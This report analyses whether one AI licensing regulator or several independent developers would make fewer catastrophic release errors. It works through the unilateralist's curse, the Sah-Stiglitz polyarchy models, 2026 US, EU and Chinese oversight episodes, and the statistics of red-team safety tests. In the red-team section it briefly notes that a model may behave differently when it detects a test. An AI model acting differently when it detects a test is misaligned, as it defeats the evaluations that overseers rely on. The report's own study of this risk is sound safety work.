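# One AI licensing regulator or the most optimistic of many developers: which makes fewer catastrophic release errors?

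## What is being compared, and who would decide?

In most countries, a company that has built a new AI system decides for itself whether the system is safe enough to release. Several companies now build systems of roughly equal power. If one kind of system is dangerous, each company must decide whether to release it, and it gets out if any one of them decides to. Under licensing, a public regulator would make that decision for all of them, and no developer could release a system without its permission. Mistakes happen under both arrangements, and this report compares which would lead to fewer catastrophic release errors.

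Suppose five developers can each release the same kind of system. The system would do more harm than good, with a true value to the world of −1 on some scale, but nobody knows this. Each developer runs tests, weighs the benefits against the dangers and makes an honest estimate of the system's value. The estimates are −1.6, −0.9, −2.1, +0.3 and −0.7. Four developers hold back. The one with the +0.3 estimate expects a small net benefit and releases the system, even though the average of the five estimates is exactly the true value of −1.

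A wrong release is the release of a system whose true value is negative. It is catastrophic when the harm is very large or cannot be undone. A wrong block holds back a system that would have done net good. All five developers followed the same rule: they released a system if its estimated value was above zero and otherwise held it.

An estimate can miss the truth in two ways. Noise is random error, too high on one occasion and too low on the next, and its measure is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical miss. Bias is systematic error in one direction. In symbols,

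estimate = V + b + e,

where V is the true value, b the bias and e the noise, which averages out to zero. A regulator that overrates every system by half a unit has a bias of b = 0.5 towards release, and an overcautious regulator has a negative b. The distinction matters because a second, independent look at a system reduces noise but does nothing about a bias that both examiners share.

We measure everything else in units of one developer's noise. The depth of harm, D, is how far the true value lies below zero, and N is the number of developers who can release the same kind of system on their own judgment. In the example, N = 5 and D = 1.

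Because D measures harm relative to the typical error in developers' estimates, a catastrophe need not have a large D. Suppose developers' estimates of a system's net value typically miss by 10 billion dollars. A system that would do 10 billion dollars of net damage then has a D of 1. One that would do 50 billion has a D of 5, and hardly any honest developer would mistake it for a benefit. But if the estimates typically miss by a trillion dollars, a trillion-dollar disaster also has a D of 1. The dangerous cases are those where the harm is huge and the developers' uncertainty about it is just as large.

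### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the pattern in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several agents can alone take a step that affects everybody. The agents in their model want only the common good, and each is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. But the group in effect acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of several honest estimates tends to lie above the truth. Each further agent adds a chance of an overestimate large enough to tip the decision, so the probability of a wrong release rises with the number of agents, N. Commercial pressure may push real developers further towards release, but the curse can arise without it.

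The same problem occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse: the bidder who most overrates the goods wins them and overpays. Bostrom and colleagues also contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which argues that many fallible judges do better than one. Adding judges makes the average of their estimates more accurate but the highest estimate less accurate. More judges therefore help when the average determines the outcome, but not when any developer can release alone, because the highest estimate then determines it.

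One of their historical cases is the rabbit in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, and many people could have introduced them. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two from England, and the population exploded. The case also shows why reversibility matters. The curse is milder when someone can undo the step, though the damage may come before anyone notices the mistake. A company can undo an AI release by switching the model off if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

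### One member decides for all

The 2016 paper describes several remedies. The agents can pool their information before anyone acts, take a majority vote, or each set a higher bar for action to allow for the others. The simplest remedy is to let the tallest agent decide. That agent takes the step if and only if they think its value is above zero, and the others do nothing, whatever they think. The choice of height is arbitrary, and any other arbitrary way of picking one agent would also work.

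In the example of the five developers, the system stays off the market if any of four developers is the "tallest" and is released if the fifth is. When any developer could release it alone, the same five estimates guaranteed release. The rule removes the curse because the outcome depends on one ordinary estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high. In a calculation for five agents, Bostrom and colleagues found that the rule gave nearly the same payoff as a far more demanding method, in which every agent works out how cautious to be given how many others could act.

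They thought it very unlikely that people would widely accept such a rule, and they noted that it gives no protection against biases or errors in the tallest member's own judgment. A licensing law gives the regulator the tallest member's role by statute, so developers must comply whether or not they accept the rule. The law does nothing about the regulator's own errors, and the case for or against a single regulator depends on how large those errors are. A lone regulator can also wrongly block a good system, and nobody else can then correct the mistake. With five developers, a good system is almost always released, because only one of them has to judge it correctly.

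In its simplest form the comparison rests on six assumptions, and real institutions strain every one of them.

- The regulator is exactly as noisy as one developer. In practice it might know less about a system than the company that built it, or more, if it sees the systems of several companies and has access to secret intelligence.
- Neither the developers nor the regulator has a bias.
- The developers' errors are independent. Companies that run the same tests and read the same research will tend to be wrong together, and five such judgments count for fewer than five.
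- The developers are naive. Each takes its own estimate at face value and ignores what the others' restraint might tell it.
- There is one decision about one kind of system, whereas a real regulator rules on many applications and may carry the same error into all of them.
- The regulator reaches everyone who could release. Here Bostrom and colleagues saw a trap: where no international law applies, deference to national laws recreates the curse between nations, because the most favourable nation is the likeliest to say yes.

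### Which public bodies can stop a release?

A public body fits the model fully if developers need its approval before releasing anything. The power to order a system off the market afterwards is weaker because it can shorten a wrong release but not prevent one. In December 2026, the bodies closest to this role are the US government, the European Commission and China's internet regulator, and only China requires developers by law to seek approval before release.

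#### The United States

Formally, the US review cannot block a release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to an essay in the legal journal Just Security, the president could not lawfully have gone further without a statute to rely on. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*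 (2026), pointed out that a major developer may decline to take part.

Ten days after the order, the government stopped two models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company pulled both models from all users. Two weeks later the department let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios described the 12 June letter as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". At the end of June the department lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had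 added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW.

This was a recall, since the letter arrived shortly after the company released the models. It was also about as close to "the tallest decides" as a modern government comes. The Commerce Secretary signed the letter, and the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

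It is less clear whether the Commerce Department could do this again if the company challenged it in court. Just Security identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis, and Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argued that this authority fits AI models poorly, partly because the department's own export-control bureau has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

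With OpenAI, officials acted before the release and by request. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, and said the government had asked for this. It got clearance for the broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says the two episodes together amount to de facto licensing. The centre criticises the administration from the left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had made the same charge in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). A White House official denied it and told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

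The denial and the charge can be reconciled. No rule required OpenAI to wait, but a competitor had just lost two products because of a letter from the same government, which made a request hard to refuse. Critics infer this motive from the timing; OpenAI described its preview only as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. The fairest reading is that the US government can delay a release by a large American company that wants to stay on good terms with it, and that nobody knows what would happen if a company refused.

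The voluntary framework settles little, because the government has kept it secret. An official confirmed that it was final on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News returned to the subject, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, starting with which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* pointed out that nobody has said what happens if the 30 days run out without a decision. The answer bears directly on the model, because the reviewer has to act to stop a system if silence means approval, whereas an overworked office blocks good systems by doing nothing if silence means refusal. The review also excludes models with openly published weights, according to クラウド Watch's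 *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), even though nobody can take those releases back.

#### The European Union and China

The European Commission has firmer powers, but they too work mostly after the fact. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, but no developer needs approval to put a general-purpose model on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can therefore end a release in Europe, but not in California.

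China comes closest to a true licensing gate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to people in mainland China must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank that holds China up as a warning, describes a registration process that turned into licensing and a government with "veto power" over the AI products its citizens can use. The institute is right that such a service cannot lawfully open to the public without registration. This veto is narrower than the one in the model, because it applies only to services inside the country and leaves out research and services offered only abroad. Much of it also concerns what a chatbot may say rather than whether a system could cause a catastrophe.

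#### The bills before Congress

None of the main American proposals would license models. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. It would license the private auditors who check the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary could use this power to block a release in advance, but release would remain the default. In a hearing, the government would have the burden of justifying the order.

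The bill includes something like the plain decision rule. Auditors would have to assess whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to asking whether V is above zero. But the Secretary could stop a model only if the danger were imminent, so a model could fail the auditors' test without giving the Secretary grounds to act.

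Two other proposals would give the government less control over releases. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a serious incident had already occurred, such as a system's unintended conduct killing ten people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model. The single decider would then be a judge, who would hear only the cases the department chose to bring. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on which state laws it would override.

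Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A month later, the FRONTIER Act was still before Congress.

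## With equal skill, how much less often does one decider err?

Suppose all six assumptions hold, so that the regulator is exactly as noisy as one developer, nobody has a bias and all errors are independent. The regulator's only advantage is that it decides alone. For systems with a D between 1 and 3, five developers still make a wrong release 3.6 to 5 times as often as the regulator. But the regulator is much more likely to block a good system, so the better arrangement depends on how harmful each mistake is.

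### The chance of a wrong release

Take a system whose true value is −D. A decider wrongly releases it if the error in the estimate is larger than D, because only then does −D + e come out above zero. If errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that an error stays below D is Φ(D). The symbol Φ stands for the normal distribution function: Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one that lies to the left of x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. The chance of a wrong release by one decider is therefore

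1 − Φ(D).

With N developers, the system stays off the market only if every one of their errors is below D. The errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all N hold back with probability Φ(D)^N. The chance that at least one of them releases the system is

1 − Φ(D)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues give a more general form of the formula that works for any distribution of errors. We calculated the values in the table and every other number in this section that has no source beside it.

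| Depth of harm | One decider | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| D = 2 | 0.023 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| D = 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

At D = 1, a single decider errs about one time in six. At least one of five developers errs more than half the time, and at least one of twenty almost always does. Bostrom and colleagues say the risk passes 50% with four agents, but it is 49.9%.

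At D = 3, N developers err almost exactly N times as often as one decider. Mistakes are so rare at that depth that two developers rarely misjudge the same system, so their risks add up. The ratio is smaller at D = 1 because a probability cannot exceed one. In percentage points, the gap is widest for mildly harmful systems. With five developers, it peaks at 53 points when D is about 0.44 and shrinks to half a point by D = 3. Half a point is still a lot if the system could cause a catastrophe. Of a thousand different systems with D = 3, one decider would release one or two, and twenty developers would release about 27.

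The error of the most optimistic developer explains these numbers. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models how panels, auctions and other procedures pass on the errors of their judges, and gives the average amount by which the highest of N estimates overshoots the truth:

m_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The overshoot is 1.16 for five estimates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. A system with a true value of −1 therefore looks, on average, like +0.16 to the most optimistic of five developers and like +0.87 to the most optimistic of twenty.

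If the developers differ in skill, the least skilled one causes most of the wrong releases. In one of Arbuzov's auction examples, ten bidders have noise ranging from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the auctions and the noisiest wins 20.5%. Similarly, five equally noisy developers wrongly release a system with a D of 2 about 11% of the time, but if one of them is twice as noisy as the others, the figure rises to 23%.

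Because D is measured in units of noise, better testing has the same effect as a larger D. A developer that averages four independent assessments halves its noise, which turns a D of 1 into a D of 2. Five developers that all did this would make a wrong release 11% of the time, less often than a single decider that made only one assessment (16%). Better evidence can therefore reduce errors more than switching to a single decider, if the four assessments are independent. A regulator with the same four assessments would make a wrong release 2.3% of the time.

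The probabilities at D = 3 are very small because the bell curve makes large errors extremely rare. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation makes large errors more common. Under it, one decider wrongly releases a system at D = 3 about 0.7% of the time, and at least one of five developers does so 3.5% of the time. Both figures are about five times as high as under the bell curve, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. The ratios in the table are therefore more trustworthy than the probabilities, at least for rare errors.

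### The price in blocked systems

If a system is worth +1, one decider wrongly blocks it 16% of the time, because the bell curve is symmetric. Five developers keep it off the market only if all five underrate it badly enough, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. For a system worth +0.5, the figures are 31% and 0.3%.

Going from one decider to five developers multiplies the risk of a wrong release by at most five, but at a value of +1 it divides the risk of a wrong block by almost 1,600.

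These blocked systems are a real loss. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives two examples from other fields of good ideas that most judges turned down. When photocopying became feasible, Xerox saw a market for it, but almost all the other major office-equipment companies did not. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes' paper on option pricing before one of them accepted it. Each idea needed only one acceptance, and would probably have had to wait if there had been only one company or one journal. But a failed photocopier would mainly have cost its maker money, while a wrongly released AI system can harm everybody.

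### Two judges in parallel or in a row

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off some thirty years before the unilateralist's curse had a name. Their 1985 paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compares two ways for a pair of fallible judges to accept or reject projects. In what they call a polyarchy, either judge can accept a project, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. In a hierarchy, both judges must approve a project.

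Let p be the probability that one judge approves a given project. A polyarchy accepts it if the first judge approves (p), or if the first rejects it and the second approves, which has probability (1 − p)p. Together that makes

p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

A hierarchy accepts it with probability p².

Judges are better than chance, so p is higher for good projects (p₁) than for bad ones (p₂). With p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.16, the values for systems worth +1 and −1 in the model above, a polyarchy accepts 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, while a hierarchy accepts 71% and 2.5%. The polyarchy always accepts more of both kinds.

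The polyarchy is the unilateralist's curse with two agents, since p(2 − p) equals 1 − (1 − p)². Arbuzov shows that both formulas hold exactly for judges with normally distributed errors. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends them to n judges, giving 1 − (1 − p)^n for the polyarchy and p^n for the hierarchy.

A hierarchy has two judges, either of whom can say no, so it is closer to a licence added on top of a developer's own check than to a lone regulator. But the comparison carries over to a single judge, who approves with probability p. That is exactly the average of the polyarchy's p(2 − p) and the hierarchy's p², so a single judge's expected payoff is always halfway between theirs. So whenever a hierarchy beats a polyarchy, a single judge also beats the polyarchy.

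To find out when that is, let a fraction α of the projects be good and gain x₁ each, while the rest are bad and lose x₂ each. Sah and Stiglitz found that the polyarchy does better if

α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

The condition concerns split decisions, because the two organisations treat a project differently only when the judges disagree about it. The polyarchy then accepts the project and the hierarchy rejects it, so the polyarchy is better if the projects that divide the judges are worth having on average. In Sah's terms, the choice is between giving a project a second chance and putting a second hurdle in its way.

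With equal stakes and equal numbers of good and bad projects, the condition simplifies to p₁ + p₂ < 1, so a second chance is better if a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. For the values 0.84 and 0.16, the sum is 1 and the two organisations perform equally well.

In the abstract of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, their first full treatment, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) leaned towards the polyarchy, writing that the conditions under which polyarchies perform better "appear to be more plausible". They started from the observation that most ideas are bad. If the judges' habits stay fixed, having mostly bad projects favours the hierarchy. But judges who know that most projects are bad will demand stronger evidence. Strict judges err mainly by rejecting good projects, and a polyarchy corrects this by giving projects a second chance. In a worked example,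 the polyarchy earned more whenever fewer than half of the projects were good.

The revised version, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), dropped the remark about plausibility from the abstract but kept the example. The journal article has the same title (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986).

### Why rare, very large losses change the verdict

Two features of that worked example matter a great deal for AI. First, a bad project loses only as much as a good one gains. Second, the judges' errors follow a uniform distribution, so no estimate can miss by more than a fixed amount. A judge can therefore set the bar above the highest estimate that any bad project could receive. If fewer than half of the projects are good, the judges in the polyarchy do this. They never accept a bad project, so adding a second judge does no harm and leads to the acceptance of some good projects that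 the first judge rejected.

Normal errors have no such limit. However high the bar, a bad system will sometimes clear it, and it will do so more often with more judges. (Developers can still lower the risk a good deal by raising their own thresholds.)

Which arrangement is better then depends on the size of the loss. Suppose one candidate system in a hundred is dangerous, the other 99 do one unit of good each, and a decider approves a good system with probability 0.84. Replacing one decider with five developers releases more of the good systems, which adds about 0.16 units per candidate, but it also releases more of the dangerous ones. If the dangerous system has a D of 1, the lone decider is better when the disaster would do more than about 37 units of harm. The threshold rises to about 180 units at a D of 2 and about 2,900 at a D of 3. A disaster thousands of times as large as the usual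 benefit outweighs the gain in all three cases.

The size of the disaster and its D are separate in this example, as they are in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where x₂ and p₂ can vary independently.

If catastrophes are easy to recognise, their size matters much less. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that even the best projects bring limited gains while the worst bring much larger losses. They found, perhaps unexpectedly, that increasing this imbalance helped the polyarchy rather than the hierarchy. They had also assumed that a project's chance of approval falls linearly with its value, so the worst projects are the easiest to spot and hardly any judge approves them. That is a fair description of a system with an obvious and terrible flaw, and it hardly matters how many developers could release such a system. The assumption fits badly where the danger is a capability nobody has found yet or a failure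 that appears only after release. The case for a single decider is therefore strongest for disasters that are both very large and hard to foresee.

### Voting rules between the extremes

Sah and Stiglitz also looked at committees that accept a project if at least k of n members approve it, where k can be anything from one member to all of them. A simple majority is best if members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and projects are worth zero on average. The more bad projects there are, or the more each one loses, the more approvals the committee should require.

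Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this on language models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items with known correct verdicts in fact-checking, mathematics, code review and judging whether answers were true. The best voting rule became stricter as false acceptances were penalized more heavily, as the theory implies. Setting the required number of approvals according to the penalties, even while treating the models' errors as independent, cut the average loss on new items from 60.25 under simple majority voting to 52.50 on their scale, or about 13%. The test supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about catastrophes, because the items were ordinary benchmark questions and a false acceptance counted at most four times as much as a false rejection.

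Committees can also reduce both kinds of error at once. If five independent judges each approve 80% of good projects and 25% of bad ones, a majority of them will approve 94% of the good and only 10% of the bad. A lone regulator with the skill of one judge cannot match this. It stops the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, but it doesn't use the other four opinions. *The Hybrid Confirmation Tree* (2026) notes that such intermediate arrangements achieve trade-offs that neither pure form can, but only by consulting more decision makers.

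### Weighing both errors together

The comparison so far has taken one true value at a time, but a regulator or a group of developers faces systems with many different values. Suppose these true values follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, as Bostrom and colleagues do in one of their calculations. Half of the candidate systems are then harmful, most of them mildly. The average payoff is each system's value times its chance of release, averaged over all systems, with a blocked system counting as zero.

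With perfect knowledge, a decider would release every good system and no bad one, for an average payoff of 1/√(2π), or 0.40. One decider with ordinary noise averages 1/(2√π), or 0.28. N naive developers average m_(N+1)/(N + 1), where m is the average overshoot given earlier, so five developers average 1.267/6, or 0.21.

| | One decider | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful systems that get out | 25% | 67% | 90% |
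| Share of good systems that stay blocked | 25% | 0.5% | almost none |
| Value lost through wrong releases | 0.058 | 0.187 | 0.309 |
| Value lost through wrong blocks | 0.058 | 0.0005 | almost none |
| Average payoff | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The lone decider loses as much by blocking good systems as by releasing bad ones. Five developers lose almost nothing by blocking good systems, but they lose more than three times as much as the lone decider by releasing bad ones. As N grows, the payoff falls towards zero, the same as the payoff from releasing everything.

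Two developers who can each release alone get exactly the same average payoff as one decider, 0.28, because the extra good systems they release make up for the extra bad ones. Adding a third developer lowers the average to 0.26.

Five developers do as well as the lone decider if the average system is worth +0.47 instead of zero, so that about 68% of all systems are beneficial. If the average is higher, the five do better, as long as harms and benefits count equally. Many ordinary software products probably meet this condition, and for them a single gatekeeper would block more benefit than it prevented harm.

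Harms should count for more when systems could be catastrophic. If the average value is again zero and everyone judges the systems as before, five naive developers do no better than a complete ban on releases once harm counts 2.1 times as much as benefit, per unit. For one decider, the ratio is 5.8. Above that, even a lone regulator does more harm than good by releasing every system that looks slightly better than nothing, so it would have to demand a margin of safety.

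## How noisy can the regulator be before it does worse?

A regulator may well understand a system less than the company that built it, which makes its estimates noisier than a developer's. Enough extra noise can make the regulator do worse than the most optimistic of several developers. The limit depends on the depth of harm, D. Against five developers, the regulator can be 62% noisier than one of them before it does worse on systems with a D of 2, but only 11% noisier on systems with a D of 4. On mildly harmful systems, it does better however noisy it is.

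### The break-even noise

Let s be the regulator's noise in units of one developer's noise, so that s = 1 means equal skill. Everything else stays as before: nobody has a bias, all errors are independent and the developers are naive. The regulator wrongly releases a system with a true value of −D if its error is larger than D, which is D/s times its own typical miss. The chance of that is

1 − Φ(D/s).

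A regulator twice as noisy as a developer therefore wrongly releases a system with a D of 2 as often as a developer wrongly releases one with a D of 1, which is 16% of the time.

The break-even noise, s*, is the noise at which the regulator makes wrong releases exactly as often as the N developers:

1 − Φ(D/s*) = 1 − Φ(D)^N.

Solving for s* gives

s* = D / Φ⁻¹(Φ(D)^N),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ and turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For five developers and a D of 2, Φ(2) is 0.977 and its fifth power is 0.891. A bell curve has 89.1% of its area to the left of 1.234, and 2 divided by 1.234 is 1.62.

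| Depth of harm | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | none | none | none |
| D = 2 | 1.62 | 2.43 | 5.97 |
| D = 3 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| D = 4 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.24 |

At a D of 1, five developers release a harmful system in 58% of cases. An unbiased regulator does better however noisy it is, because it releases a harmful system only when its error is positive, and half of its errors are negative. Extreme noise brings its error rate close to 50% but never above it. There is therefore no break-even noise at a D of 1, or at any D below 1.13 with five developers, 1.50 with ten and 1.82 with twenty.

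A regulator that tossed a coin would also block half of all good systems, while five developers would block almost none, so this result is not a reason to regulate by coin toss.

### Why the margin is thinnest for the worst releases

Take a regulator with a noise of 1.5 and compare it with five developers.

| Depth of harm | Regulator with s = 1.5 | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 25% | 58% |
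| D = 2 | 9.1% | 11% |
| D = 3 | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| D = 4 | 0.38% | 0.016% |

When D is 1, the regulator makes less than half as many wrong releases as the most optimistic developer, but when D is 4, it makes 24 times as many.

Having five developers instead of one multiplies a small risk by about five at every depth of harm, while noise changes how fast the risk falls as the harm gets deeper. Going from a D of 3 to a D of 4 makes one developer's error 43 times rarer, from 1 in 740 to 1 in 32,000. For a regulator with 1.5 times a developer's noise, the same step is only from 2 to 2.67 of its own standard deviations, so its error becomes only six times rarer. Once the harm is deep enough, the noisier regulator therefore errs more often than the five developers combined.

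The mathematics of the bell curve gives a rule of thumb. Far from the centre, the chance of a miss larger than D shrinks roughly like e^(−D²/2) for a developer and like e^(−D²/2s²) for the regulator. Setting N times the first equal to the second, and assuming that s is close to 1, gives

s* ≈ 1 + ln N / D².

For five developers and a D of 4, this approximation gives a break-even noise of 1.10, close to the exact 1.11. It depends on the square of the depth but only on the logarithm of the number of developers, so going from five developers to twenty at a D of 4 raises the exact break-even noise only from 1.11 to 1.24.

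How much this weakens the case for licensing depends on which dangerous systems are likely to appear. At a D of 4, the developers are already reliable, and even the noisy regulator fails only once in 260 cases. Most wrong releases happen when D is low, where the regulator does better than the developers. Suppose that systems with a D of 1 and a D of 4 are equally common. Replacing the five developers with a regulator with a noise of 1.5 prevents about 33 wrong releases per hundred systems of the first kind and adds about 0.37 per hundred of the second. The developers would then cause less total harm only if a disaster at a D of 4 did more than about 90 times as much damage as one at a D of 1. That is possible, since damage can vary separately from D.

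Averaging over many systems gives yet another answer. Over the same bell curve of true values as before, a single decider with noise s has an average payoff of

1/√(2π(1 + s²)).

This equals the five developers' payoff of 0.21 when s is about 1.6, and the ten developers' payoff when s is about 2.6. Both comparisons count blocked benefits as well as released harms. If only released harm counts, the regulator's noise can rise to about 16 before the regulator releases as much harm as five developers do, because they release two-thirds of all harmful systems. Mild cases make up most of an average like this, so it is a poor guide to the rare severe ones.

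### Errors with fatter tails

Much of the tightening of the limit at large depths comes from assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Under the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution, the break-even noise against five developers is about 30 at a D of 1, which is hardly a limit, and falls to 2.21 at a D of 2, 1.60 at a D of 3 and 1.40 at a D of 4. If the tails are even fatter, so that doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer, the break-even noise levels off as D grows. It settles at the cube root of N, which is 1.71 for five developers.

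Fat tails help the regulator in these examples because everybody has them, but they hurt it if only its own errors have them. A regulator's typical miss could be no larger than a developer's, yet it could occasionally be badly wrong, perhaps because an office misreads a technical report or gives a case to the wrong person. If its errors follow a Laplace distribution with s = 1 and the developers' follow a bell curve, the regulator makes a wrong release at a D of 3 slightly more often than all five developers together, 0.72% against 0.67%. At a D of 4, it makes one 11 times as often as they do. Two deciders with the same standard deviation can therefore differ greatly on the cases that matter most, and a record of ordinary decisions would barely show the difference.

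### How little a clean test proves about rare harms

Evidence about rare harms is weak, whether a regulator or a developer reads it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how weak it is for a common kind of safety test, in which evaluators give a system a fixed set of prompts and count the harmful answers.

Suppose a decider wants to tell a system that gives harmful answers at rate p from a safer one that gives them at a fraction r of that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer at all, the odds that the system is the worse one shrink by the factor

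[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

For a rate of one in a thousand, a safer system with half that rate and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, the factor is 0.77. A decider who began with even odds would lower the probability of the worse system from 50% to about 44%. To shrink the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the test needs at least

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts, all without a harmful answer. Harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

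Kaur sets τ at 1/(L × O₀), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to needlessly delay a safe one, and O₀ is the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. A regulator that starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs a τ of 0.01. The table gives Kaur's figures for that τ, next to the chance that a system with the stated rate of harm would give no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the number in the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit.

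| Rate of harmful answers | Clean prompts needed | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 | 98% |

Ordinary tests are adequate for common harms. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, they would need to be more than 40 times as large, and for one in 100,000 they would exceed the 100,000 prompts that Kaur takes as a feasible maximum. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.57%, which could still mean up to about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests.

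Real tests are weaker than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on one template. If each template has 25 variations and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur also points out that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. However, the rates are assumptions, as Kaur acknowledges, and nobody has measured how often the most dangerous kinds of failure occur. The calculation therefore gives the size of test that a claim of safety would require, but it cannot establish that a particular catastrophic risk is too rare to test for.

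Weak evidence also affects the comparison, because more noise means a smaller D for the same system. If everyone's noise doubles, a D of 4 becomes a D of 2. Both arrangements become far more dangerous, but the regulator's break-even noise rises from 1.11 to 1.62. The regulator can therefore be noisier relative to a developer before it does worse, provided that the poor evidence does not also lead all the developers into the same mistake.

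### Would the regulator know more or less than a laboratory?

A regulator that only reads the developer's test results cannot add to the evidence in them by rescoring or regrouping them. Kaur makes this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. To be less noisy than the developer, a regulator must run its own tests or bring in knowledge that the developer lacks.

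Better testers can provide much stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a team of experts extracts a dangerous capability from 90% of the systems that have it and raises a false alarm on 10% of those that don't. One failed attempt by this team is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the team also raised an alarm on 85% of harmless systems, five failed attempts would be weaker evidence than that one. How well a test separates dangerous systems from safe ones therefore matters more than how often it succeeds. Measuring this requires a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but that almost none publish how often their testers succeed on them. A regulator with access to several companies' systems could use one company's model as the reference for another's.

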